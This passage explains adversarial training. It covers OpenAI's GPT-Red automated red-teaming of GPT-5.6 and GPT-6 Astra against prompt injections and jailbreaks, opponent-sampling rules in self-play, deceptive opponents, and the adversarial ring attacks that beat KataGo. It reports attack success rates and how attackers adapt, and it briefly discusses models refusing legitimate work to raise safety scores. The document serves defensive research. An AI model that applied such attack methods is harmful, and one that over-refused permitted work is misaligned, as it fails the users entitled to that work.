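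Some of these improvements are very large. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of the stored imitation attacks, compared with only 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which had not trained on attacks from a strong automated red-teamer. The results on the stronger half and the new tasks are less reassuring, because nearly half the attacks in the worst set still worked. OpenAI notes that mistakes and ambiguities in the tests can keep any model from reaching 100%, so some of those failures may be scoring errors. OpenAI also ran the live indirect test without the extra protections in its commercial products, which would stop some attacks that work on the model.

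The direct-injection results show why failing to find successful attacks is weak evidence that a model is safe. GPT-Red succeeded in only 0.05% of its attempts against GPT-5.6, even though it could adapt its attacks to that model. A stored set of attacks from a specialised attacker succeeded about 80 times as often. The tasks differed, and scoring errors could account for some of the gap. Even so, a developer who relied only on GPT-Red's live attacks would have concluded that there were almost no successful attacks left to find.

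The live indirect result also looks different if the attacker can keep trying. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the exact success rate was 3.77% per attempt for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker with $n$ attempts would succeed at least once with probability

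$$1-(1-0.0377)^n$$

which is 44% for 15 attempts. The real figure is probably lower, because success tends to be concentrated in a few vulnerable scenarios. It is still a mistake to compare the 3.77% directly with GPT-Red's 84% against GPT-5.1, which counts the scenarios where it found any successful attack.

### Old human attacks and new ones

GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack that OpenAI replayed against it. One attack appeared to succeed at first, but a person checked it and found that the automatic grader had made a mistake. The attacks were written in 2025, months before GPT-5.6 was released, so the result doesn't show how the model would perform against people who could see its responses and change their approach.

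GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack in the 2025 set but was much more vulnerable to a newer collection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported tests by Gray Swan, a company that runs prompt-injection contests, on 1,810 attacks selected from its contests earlier that year. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks' estimated success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 27.0%.

The newer attacks covered coding and computer use as well as tool use, and Gray Swan had selected them, so the two sets differed in more than age. Both sets were stored attacks, however. A person writing new attacks against GPT-5.6 could study its replies, drop whatever failed and design attacks to suit its weaknesses. Adaptive attacks like these have broken other published defences, so neither the 0% nor the 27.0% is an upper limit on what people could achieve.

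### From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI continued the GPT-Red training with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injections, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so attacks succeeded about one-eighteenth as often. Astra also resisted 99.99% of the direct injections.

The improvement was smaller against Gray Swan's attacks. Their success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a little under a third of the earlier rate. If the attempts in each scenario are independent, this implies an average success rate of at least 0.6% per attempt, nearly three times the 0.21% in OpenAI's test. The comparison is rough because the scenarios were different, but OpenAI's automated attacks no longer seem to be the hardest ones for Astra.

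Near-perfect scores also make it harder to keep improving the attacker. *GPT-Red* predicts that more robust defenders will provide better training for the next attacker, which will then help train even better defenders. This could work while the attacker still wins sometimes. But an attacker that wins once in 10,000 attempts gets very few rewards to learn from, although feedback on near misses could help. OpenAI has already retired two older sets of prompt-injection tests because recent models pass almost all of them.

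### Jailbreaks and unnecessary refusals

The improvement in GPT-5.6 did not extend to jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) found Sol similar to its recent predecessors, especially GPT-5.5, in tests where the attacker adjusted its approach over several messages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the versions released in ChatGPT that August, found no clear gain either. This fits GPT-Red's training, which included less practice with jailbreaks and long conversations than with prompt injections. Training against GPT-Red seems to have strengthened GPT-5.6 mainly against the kinds of attack GPT-Red had practiced most.

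Astra did better, refusing a high proportion of jailbreak prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data. These prompts made up half of OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests. Astra also improved on earlier models in long conversations with attackers quite different from those in its training. Attacks from held-out adversaries are stronger evidence of robustness than new attacks from a familiar one, though these adversaries also came from inside OpenAI.

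A model can get a better safety score by refusing more work. The defender's reward discourages it from abandoning the tasks in the training scenarios, but it might still refuse other requests unnecessarily. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red* reports that GPT-5.6 kept its normal abilities and did no worse on tests designed to detect unnecessary refusals, but gives no figures. GPT-5.6 launched with stricter cybersecurity safeguards that OpenAI acknowledged could get in the way of legitimate users. Those safeguards include separate systems that monitor the model, so any added difficulty for users is not evidence that training against GPT-Red made the model itself refuse more.

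OpenAI reports that Astra answers harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and refuses fewer harmless ones. That comparison covers requests on sensitive topics, but an agent trained against prompt injections could make a different mistake, such as ignoring the installation steps in a project's setup guide because they look like an attacker's commands. A test for this would have to include files with instructions that the user wants the agent to follow.

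## How the defender learns from the population

Two developers can train on the same opponents and end up with different defenders. If the guard with three entrances faces 90% of attacks at A and 5% each at B and C, effort at A stops 18 times as many attacks as the same effort at B or C. A guard that minimises its average loss therefore puts all its effort at A.

| Guard's split | Average loss in training | Worst loss |
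|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.10 | 1 |
| (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The population contains every possible attack, yet the guard in the first row is exactly as exploitable as one that never faced an attack at B or C. A developer can fix this without adding opponents, either by changing how often each opponent appears or by letting the defender remember what the current opponent has done.

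### How often to meet each opponent

The simplest rule is *uniform sampling*, which gives every opponent the same share of the episodes, as in fictitious play. Each share shrinks as the population grows. With 10,000 episodes and 100 opponents, the defender trains against each opponent for only 100 episodes. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) describes this dilution and states that the choice of opponents strongly affects how good the final policy is.

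PSRO normally uses *equilibrium weights*. Most opponents may get no weight, which saves training time, but the developer first has to fill in the payoff table. The weights also don't produce a balanced defender by themselves. In the guard's game they are 1/3 for each entrance, and against that mix the even split scores no better than any other strategy, so PSRO has to keep a mixture of defenders.

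A third rule gives priority to opponents that still win. AlphaStar used a version called *prioritized fictitious self-play*. If $w_j$ is the defender's win rate against opponent $j$, that opponent's share of training is

$$p_j = \frac{(1-w_j)^2}{\sum_k (1-w_k)^2}$$

With win rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the numerators are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, and dividing by their sum gives the second row of this table:

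| Rule | Win rate 0.9 | Win rate 0.5 | Win rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| $(1-w)^2$ | 1% | 23% | 76% |
| $w(1-w)$ | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 70% uniform, 30% $(1-w)^2$ | 24% | 30% | 46% |

Priority helps the guard by making attacks more frequent at poorly guarded entrances. If A is well guarded and B isn't, training moves effort to B. As long as training changes the split in small steps, this continues until all three entrances are equally guarded. The guard still minimises an average, but the changing weights on the attacks lead it to the split that is best in the worst case. If it switched to a full best response each time, it would overshoot and go back to chasing the attacker from entrance to entrance.

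The squared rule works badly with an unbeatable opponent. If the population in the table also included the attacker whose pass no guard can refuse, that attacker would get 48% of the training. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* gives $w(1-w)$ as an alternative, which favours opponents of about the defender's own level. This formula gives no training time to an unbeatable attacker, but also none to one that the defender hasn't yet beaten but could learn to beat. Regret, which GOAT uses to choose partners, can distinguish these two cases but is harder to calculate.

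### Forgetting

A neural network stores its responses to all opponents in the same weights. Each training step adjusts those weights to improve play in the most recent episodes, regardless of the effect on play against other opponents. A defender that stops meeting an opponent can therefore lose the ability to beat it, even if that opponent was once easy. Keeping old opponents in the population prevents this, because a change that damages an old skill then lowers the defender's reward.

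Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, tested three sampling rules on small drones, one chasing and one fleeing. Each side trained for 13 rounds against frozen opponents. One method used only the latest opponent, another sampled all of them uniformly, and a third used the 70/30 mix in the last row of the table. The researchers then played each method's final pursuer and evader against those of the other two methods, and scored each method by the win rate of its weaker role. The latest-opponent method scored 0.27, uniform sampling 0.40 and the mix 0.59. With more varied starting positions near the centre of the arena, the scores were 0.15, 0.19 and 0.44. Each score averages only three training runs, but the order was the same in both tests. Measuring the win rates required about 6% more simulation.

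The priority rule also made the pursuer worse at catching hovering drones, one of its easiest tasks. The population included scripted evaders that hovered, flew in circles or flew in figures of eight, and the sampler treated all three as one opponent with a single win rate. As the pursuer got better at catching the moving ones, the sampler chose the whole group less often, and the pursuer caught fewer of the hovering ones. When Sánchez Roncero and colleagues gave hovering its own entry in the sampler, the pursuer regained the skill. A developer who groups a library of network attacks under one score could have the same problem.

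Training can also rely too much on old opponents. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found that a card-game agent scored 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points higher in three tests when it trained against its current policy than when it trained against saved copies of itself. The paper suggests that a current opponent exposes mistakes the agent is still making. The training budget was small, and the paper notes that old copies might help in a longer run.

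OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 used both. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the program played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Each old version had a score that determined how often it appeared, and the score fell when the current program beat that version. Old versions almost disappeared from training when the program was improving quickly, but a wide range of them returned when progress slowed.

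Prioritised sampling doesn't always make a policy harder to exploit. In *FootsiesGym*, McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026) trained agents for a simple fighting game with four methods. The agents trained with prioritised sampling did better in direct matches than those trained with the other three methods. But when the researchers trained new adversaries against the finished agents, the prioritised-sampling agents were not significantly less exploitable than those trained with ordinary self-play. All four methods were only lightly tuned, so this is weak evidence against prioritised sampling. It is better evidence against judging a defender by its matches with other defenders, since another method beat ordinary self-play in direct matches but produced the most consistently exploited agents.

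### Working out who the opponent is

A policy without memory needs one compromise for all its opponents, such as the guard's even split, which loses 2/3 whichever attacker comes. A defender that remembers can do better if it faces the same opponent for several rounds. If one attacker comes ten nights in a row and always tries A, a guard that splits its effort evenly every night can expect 6.67 break-ins. A guard that starts with an even split and then puts all its effort wherever the last attack came can expect 0.67.

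Usually the evidence is less clear, and the defender needs a *belief*, a probability for each type of opponent that it updates as it observes more. Suppose half of all intruders explore the network and half go straight for their target, and that explorers scan on 80% of their steps and direct intruders on 20%. After one scan, the probability that the intruder is an explorer is 80%. After two scans in a row it is

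$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2+0.2^2} \approx 94\%$$

A defender can act cautiously while its belief is uncertain and specialise as it becomes more confident.

Many recent systems skip the explicit calculation and give a network the history of the episode, so that it learns which details matter. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such a network identifies its opponent. A simple classifier given the network's internal summary of the game could identify the opponent far more often than chance. But in their chasing and foraging games, every method they tested did worse against opponents that had not been in its training. A network that has learned to distinguish a fixed set of opponents may mistake a new opponent for one of them.

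### Tests on unfamiliar opponents

Jing, Li and colleagues (2025) compared hand-written and generated opponents directly in *An Open-Ended Learning Framework for Opponent Modeling*. They trained five kinds of agent against 30 scripts, against 30 self-play policies, and against 30 policies from a generator. The generator trained six policies at a time for 25 rounds, rewarding them for scoring well and for behaving differently enough that a classifier could tell them apart by their records. The researchers ranked the 150 policies by how well each did against an opponent trained to beat it, and kept every fifth one.

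In the tests, a new opponent took over every 10 episodes, 90 times in all. The agents trained on generated opponents generally did best, especially against opponents they had never faced. This was clearest in Overcooked and in a game where the agent must escape three predators. Removing the reward for either strength or variety usually made the results worse. All three populations were the same size, so the advantage can't have come from having more opponents.

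Opponent modelling was less reliable. Jing and colleagues included an agent that copied good responses without using any information about its opponent. Three established modelling methods outperformed this agent in training but often did worse than it against unfamiliar opponents. Only the team's own method, a Transformer that takes the opponent's recent behaviour as input, outperformed it both in training and against unfamiliar opponents. Some of the established methods also got worse in the predator game as the number of training opponents grew.

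*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to adapt by taking notes. The model plays several games in a row against the same opponent, writes down what went wrong after each one, and reads its notes before the next. Its reward is the improvement from one game to the next. These improvements add up to the score of the last game, so the model can lose early games while it tests the opponent without lowering its total reward.

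For tic-tac-toe, MAGE trained against a program that searches ahead, players that favour certain patterns, and players that move at random. A model trained against one fixed opponent did slightly better than MAGE against MCTS-100, the search program used in the main test. MAGE reached a 100% success rate sooner against MCTS-1000, a stronger program that neither model had trained against. Success here means a draw, since winning against MCTS-1000 is nearly impossible.

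The proportions of training opponents also mattered, with the model succeeding against MCTS-100 67.2% of the time when search programs made up half of the mix and 57.8% when the mix leaned towards the pattern players. Success fell to 54.7% when the training algorithm compared rewards from games against different opponents. Drawing a weak opponent can then look like good play, so it is better to compare games against the same opponent.

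MAGE's draw rate against MCTS-1000 rose from 81.2% in the first game to 100% in the last. Yang and colleagues attribute the rise to adaptation, but their standard measure counts a series as a success if the model succeeds at least once. If they counted draws the same way, a model with a constant 81.2% chance of drawing each game would reach 99.3% after three games without learning anything.

Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, measured what a player gains and loses by adapting. Their program plays Leduc poker, for which a computer can calculate both the equilibrium strategy and exact best responses. It first learns to predict its opponents while playing the equilibrium strategy, then learns to move towards the best response. In this second stage, the weight on equilibrium play is

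$$\lambda(\varepsilon) = 0.35\,\max\!\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\varepsilon}{0.40}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the opponent's exploitability. Against an opponent with $\varepsilon$ of 0.40 or more, the program learns a pure best response. Against an opponent with no weaknesses, 35% of the weight stays on equilibrium play.

After training on 50 opponents, the program faced 12 new ones. On average it won 0.106 big blinds (a standard betting unit in poker) more per hand than the equilibrium strategy did with the same cards. It did better than the equilibrium strategy against eight of the 12, but most of the average gain comes from one extremely reckless player, against whom it gained 0.821. Without that player, the average gain is about 0.04. It did worst against a player who calls slightly too often, where it did 0.171 worse than equilibrium play. Caen and colleagues think it bluffed too much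 against someone who rarely folds. The researchers made the test opponents by the same method as the training ones, so they were new only in a limited sense.

The program lost 0.050 a hand more against the equilibrium strategy than that strategy would have lost against itself. Caen and colleagues describe this as near-equilibrium safety, but the result doesn't show how much the program would lose to a player who looked for its weaknesses, because an equilibrium player doesn't look for them.

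### Opponents that pretend to be someone else

If a guard always covers the last entrance attacked, an attacker who knows this can switch entrances every night and always get in after the first night. Over ten nights, the expected number of break-ins is 9.67, compared with 6.67 for a guard that never adapts.

An attacker with one valuable target can be more patient. It attacks A for nine nights, pretending to be someone who only ever attacks A, and on the tenth night it goes to B, which is now unguarded. If the last break-in is $k$ times as harmful as an ordinary one, the expected losses are

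$$\text{adaptive guard: } \tfrac{2}{3} + k \qquad\qquad \text{even split: } 6 + \tfrac{2}{3}k$$

Adapting is worse than not adapting if $k$ is greater than 16. An intruder who spends a week on clumsy, worthless attacks before stealing a customer database could easily exceed that.

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies this kind of pretence in games where a defender first learns what an attacker wants, then commits to a plan. The attacker consistently acts as though it had different aims. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) points out that the defender then learns the best plan against the pretended aims, which is probably a poor plan against the real ones. In randomly generated games, defenders that accounted for such deception did significantly better than those that ignored it.

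Adapting can weaken a defender even when the first opponent is not pretending. In *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition* (2022), agents that adapted to one exploiting opponent became easier for a second opponent to exploit. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) found that training with varied partners taught agents to adapt within an episode, which left them open to extortion. When both sides could extort each other, they ended up cooperating, but a defender can't expect an intruder to cooperate.

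The defender can protect itself by trusting its model of the opponent only partly. In a *restricted Nash response*, the defender trains against an opponent that behaves as the model predicts with probability $p$ and otherwise plays its best response to the defender. According to *Safe Equilibrium* (2022), some values of $p$ make the defender much less exploitable while reducing only slightly what it gains from the opponent's mistakes.

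The guard from the start of this section doesn't have such a favorable tradeoff. Each reduction of 0.1 in its worst loss adds 0.17 to its average loss, so its best choice is always one extreme or the other. It should put everything on A if $p$ is above 37% and split its effort evenly if $p$ is below that. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) proposes another protection: the agent builds a deliberately conservative model from the evidence so far and certifies the resulting strategy before using it.

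### What robustness costs

A defender that prepares for the worst may do its ordinary job less well. For the guard, going from no protection at B and C to an even split raises the average loss from 0.10 to 0.67. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, measured this cost in teams of cooperating agents, any one of which an adversary might take over. These are the teams' scores when there was no attack:

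| Training method | Foraging | Covering landmarks | StarCraft II battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no adversaries | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| EIR-MAPPO | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Gen-Maxmin | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| RAP | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| BATPAL (Kazari and Dán's method) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The three existing robust methods lost a lot of performance in foraging and almost none in StarCraft, so the loss depends heavily on the task. The foraging figures exaggerate the loss because their scale covers only the range from 0.4 to 0.74 in the game's own units. In those units, the three methods scored between 8% and 18% lower than ordinary training.

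BATPAL seems to avoid the drawback by adapting. It sorts possible attackers into four levels by how much they harm an ordinary team, and trains the most damaging attacker it can find within each level. The agents learn to estimate whether there is an attacker, which teammate it controls and how severe it is, so they don't have to be cautious when there is no attack. When Kazari and Dán removed this estimate, the team's score without an attack fell from 1.00 to 0.81 in the landmark task. In StarCraft, the score without an attack hardly changed, but the win rate against one unfamiliar attacker fell from 72% to 33%.

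How the attackers were generated also mattered. One team trained with four fixed attackers, chosen to differ in how much harm they did and how easy they were to detect. It won 42% of its games against the same unfamiliar attacker. A second attacker had learned to balance damage against the risk of detection. Against it, that team won 14% of its games, BATPAL won 52%, and a team that knew the attacker's type and had trained against it won 83%. None of these attackers could change type partway through an episode, so BATPAL has not been tested against one that earns the team's trust as a harmless teammate and then switches plans.

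## Why real adversaries use strategies the population lacks

An attacker that earns a team's trust and then turns on it is one example of a strategy that a training population can lack. There are five reasons why a real adversary may do something the defender never practised against:

1. The simulator has no such action.
2. The simulator has the action, but the developer's *threat model* (the assumptions about what an adversary can do and wants) or the attacker's reward rules it out.
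3. The search for opponents never finds the strategy.
4. The search finds it, but the defender rarely trains against it.
5. The real adversary studies the finished defender and adapts to it.

Each calls for a different repair, and a repair for one may do nothing about the others.

### A window the simulator leaves out

Suppose the guard protecting three entrances has trained perfectly and splits its effort evenly among them. But the real building also has a window, which nobody put in the simulator. The guard spends no effort there, so an attack through the window always succeeds.

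| | Simulator | Real building |
|---|---|---|
| Ways in | A, B, C | A, B, C, window |
| Guard's split | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) |
| Loss to the best attack | 2/3 | 1 |
| Lowest loss any guard could guarantee | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Exploitability | 0 | 1/4 |

Double oracle would stop at the even split, which is correct for the simulator. A longer search or a larger population would give the same split, because every simulated attacker has to choose A, B or C. To train the guard to defend the window, the developer has to add it as a possible attack and also give the guard a way to move effort there, because the guard's policy only splits effort over the three entrances.

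Every generator that works inside a simulator, including those in CyGym and Trident, can only produce attacks made up of actions the simulator includes. If those actions are scans, exploits and escalations, no generated attacker will call the help desk and ask for a new password.

### Strategies that training rules out, misses or neglects

Now suppose the simulator does include every way in, but entrance C is on an upper floor and the developer assumes that attackers dislike climbing. The simulated attacker gets a reward of 1 for getting in and a penalty of 0.7 for going to C. Against a guard that splits its effort evenly between A and B, it can expect 0.5 at either one and only 0.3 at C. It therefore never goes to C, so the guard has no reason to cover C, and a real attacker with a good ladder would get in there every time.

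Developers often have good reasons for such restrictions. GPT-Red normally has to put its whole attack in one place, and the driving researchers reject crashes that nobody could avoid. These rules make training more useful, but the defender learns nothing about whatever they exclude. This cause is easy to look for because developers wrote the rules down, and they can reconsider any rule that excludes too much.

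A search can also miss an attack that is permitted and well rewarded. If an attack takes 20 correct steps in a row, with five options at each step, an attacker that chooses at random will complete it about once in 95 trillion episodes. Rewards for partial progress help only if the developer knows what progress towards an unknown attack looks like.

Neglect is harder to notice because the neglected strategies still appear in the list of training opponents. The guard that faced 90% of its attacks at A had also faced attacks at B and C, but it still left both of those entrances unguarded.

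### An adversary that studies the finished defender

An attacker gains from studying a defender only if the defender has a weakness. In the original building, the guard that splits its effort evenly loses 2/3 however long an attacker watches it. But no defender of realistic size is perfect, and the last round of training may leave weaknesses that no opponent in the population was trained to exploit. Once the developer freezes and deploys the defender, an adversary can take as long as it likes to find them.

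*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes attack and defence agents for a simulated humanoid robot that kept revising their methods in response to each other. The defender limited how fast the robot's reported progress could change, so a later attack falsified the progress slowly enough to stay under the limit. Another attack kept a false sensor reading just below the alarm threshold. A fixed library could hardly have included these attacks, because they depend on numbers the defender had only just chosen.

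The defences helped only a little. Without a defender, the attacks disrupted 30 of 40 missions. In 90 runs that combined those 30 attacks with a defender, the robot reached its goal in only 11. The other ten attacks failed without a defender, but in 30 runs that combined them with one, the robot reached its goal in only 14. The defences may sometimes have caused the failures themselves, although they never did so when there was no attack.

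### What a low training loss guarantees

How much worse can a defender do in use than in training? Let $\beta(\mu)$ be the share of training episodes with opponent $\mu$, as before, and let $\rho(\mu)$ be that opponent's share of real encounters. Let $\ell(\mu)$ be the finished defender's expected loss to it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The *total variation distance* between the two distributions is

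$$\mathrm{TV}(\beta,\rho)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_\mu|\rho(\mu)-\beta(\mu)|$$

It is 0 if the real opponents match the training opponents exactly, and 1 if the two groups have no opponent in common. The difference between the real loss and the training loss is then

$$\sum_\mu \rho(\mu)\ell(\mu)-\sum_\mu\beta(\mu)\ell(\mu)=\sum_\mu\big(\rho(\mu)-\beta(\mu)\big)\ell(\mu)\;\le\sum_{\mu:\,\rho(\mu)>\beta(\mu)}\big(\rho(\mu)-\beta(\mu)\big)=\mathrm{TV}(\beta,\rho)$$

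The inequality drops the opponents that are less common in reality than in training, since they can only reduce the difference, and replaces each remaining loss with its maximum of 1. The last step works because both sets of shares add up to 1, so the total increase in share among opponents that are more common in reality equals the total decrease among the others. Each total is therefore half of the sum in the definition.

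For example, a guard trained on equal numbers of attacks at A and B splits its effort between them and loses 0.5. If 20% of real attacks come at C and 40% each at A and B, the distance is 0.2. The bound on the guard's loss is then 0.7, and its actual loss is 0.6.

If every real attacker uses the window, the distance is 1 and the bound becomes 1.5, which is uninformative because no loss can exceed 1. The developer also cannot calculate the distance from training records, because they contain no information about how often real attackers use a strategy that was never sampled.

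Against a single determined adversary, another limit is more informative. If opponent $\mu$ makes up a share $\beta(\mu)$ of training and the average training loss is $L$, then

$$\ell(\mu)\le\frac{L}{\beta(\mu)}$$

because $\beta(\mu)\ell(\mu)$ is one of the terms in $L$ and none of the others is negative. With an average loss of 0.01, an opponent that made up 5% of training can cause an expected loss of at most 0.2. For an opponent that made up 0.1%, the limit is 10, which is useless. An opponent that is rare in training can therefore be as unconstrained as one that is missing.

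A defender may still succeed against a new opponent despite these limits, because they treat any two strategies as either identical or unrelated. An attacker who arrives at 9:00 and one who arrives at 9:01 count as completely different, though a guard that stops one will surely stop the other. A defender's protection against new opponents has to come from such similarities, and only experiments can show how far it extends.

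### Robots that lose to an opponent on the floor

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) began the line of experiments that has tested this most directly. An *adversarial policy* is an opponent trained to make one particular agent, the victim, fail. It acts in the same environment as the victim but can't tamper with the victim's inputs or program.

One of their games has two simulated humanoid robots, a runner that must cross a line and a blocker that must stop it. Like all the victims, the runner had trained by self-play against older versions of its opponent for at least 680 million steps. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps. The new blocker never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, but it won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

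To find out why, they replaced the runner's information about the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value. The runner then won 99% of games against the adversarial blocker, so the blocker had been winning by affecting what the runner observed, not by getting in its way. Against a normal blocker, the same change made the runner worse, as expected.

The runner coped well with most strange behaviour and failed only against behaviour that a search had selected to defeat it. A blocker that moved at random and one that lay limp each won less than 1% of games. A developer who tested the runner on a few such opponents would have wrongly concluded that it was robust.

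The attack worked better against some victims than others. In a sumo game, where a player who falls over loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games when it tried to tackle the kneeling robot, but against two other victims the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents.

Further training against the adversarial blocker made the runner resistant to it. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack and found another blocker that beat the retrained runner, this time by physically interfering with it. They suggested that enough rounds of attack and retraining might protect an agent against a range of adversaries.

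### How weak players beat KataGo

The robots were clumsier than people, so a stronger agent might have been harder to fool. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked the Go program KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations before each move. The attackers could run its network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

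The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers then gave KataGo a hand-written rule against passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

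Another attack exposed a more serious weakness. The new adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and often failed to detect the danger until one move before the capture. When KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move, which makes it much stronger than any human, the adversary won 97% of games. At 10 million steps per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games, though a move at that setting can take more than an hour on a good home computer.

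This adversary beats a program that beats professionals, yet amateurs can beat the adversary. Czarnecki and colleagues' idealised spinning top doesn't allow for such a player, because a strategy in a high layer should beat everything below it. There may be few cycles near the top of Go among strategies that play well in general, but an adversary doesn't need to be one of those strategies.

The trap was also simple enough for a person to learn. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo program run by someone else. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would make a professional practically certain to beat any opponent. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

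### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring trap was already under way. This stopped the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the newer networks, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

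Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In each case, they trained a new adversary against the finished defender. These are the new adversaries' win rates with ring attacks, including a figure for the December 2023 network at the higher search setting from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*:

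| Defender | Defence | KataGo's search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 network | Practice from ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 network | The same, for longer | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 network | The same, for longer | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 network | Positions from newer adversaries added | 65,536 | 56% |
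| Nine-round network | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries received different amounts of training, so the table can't show which defence is best. The rise from 47% to 65%, for example, doesn't mean more practice made KataGo weaker. But no defence brought a new adversary's win rate close to zero at these settings.

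KataGo's December 2023 network also had a weakness unrelated to rings. Another adversary got it to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 steps per move, but won less often when KataGo searched more. Training the adversary took only 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

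The nine-round defence was closest to what Gleave and colleagues had suggested. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained until it could win again or ran out of computing time. KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the adversary, more than 200 times the original share of ring positions. With enough search, it could beat every adversary it had trained against, but the ninth and final adversary, which it had not faced in training, won 42% of games.

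Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary that had never played against the versions from the earlier rounds, using less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defender. It won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 search steps, but only 4% at 4,096 steps. The nine rounds therefore protected KataGo against an attack that took little computation to train, as long as KataGo searched long enough.

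The third defence tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network. Such a network builds up its representation of the board from small patches, so it might have learned a local test for whether stones are safe that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a strong Go program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. A ring adversary still beat it in 78% of games. Even the original adversary, which had not been trained against this program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 search steps.

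We can use the five causes to diagnose this failure. Self-play had produced too few large rings for KataGo to learn from. The simulator wasn't missing an action, since KataGo practised on the same board with the same moves, and the reward didn't rule out the trap, since a win counts the same however a player gets it. Adding ring positions and then raising the adversary's share of practice to 18% should have fixed both discovery and neglect, but it did so only for the rings that the adversaries had found.

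The attackers changed the size of the ring, its place on the board or the stones inside it, and the networks failed again. To a person, these are minor variations on the old rings, and the same defence works against all of them. KataGo generalised less from the rings it had seen than a beginner would. Repeated attack and defence in a simulator can therefore leave agents vulnerable to a whole class of attacks, even when the population contains many examples of it.

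Tseng and colleagues still think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, because any fixed attack took little computation to stop. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them, so the main need is a way to find more varied attacks with less computation. They also suggest that PSRO, which they did not try, might find and remove such weaknesses.

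### KataGo since 2024

Later work has returned to network design. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes a network that alternates KataGo-style layers with transformer layers. It plays better overall and handles circular patterns better. KataGo itself gained transformer networks in 2026, and AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports that they make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. That report concerns ordinary games, which the vision transformer also played very well, so only a newly trained adversary could show whether the weakness is gone. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator includes circular groups among the things that are still difficult for Go programs.

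In July 2026, the leading Korean Go professional Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo by two games to one. He began with a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). He lost the first game heavily, then chose an opening that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5 (천, *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*, 2026).

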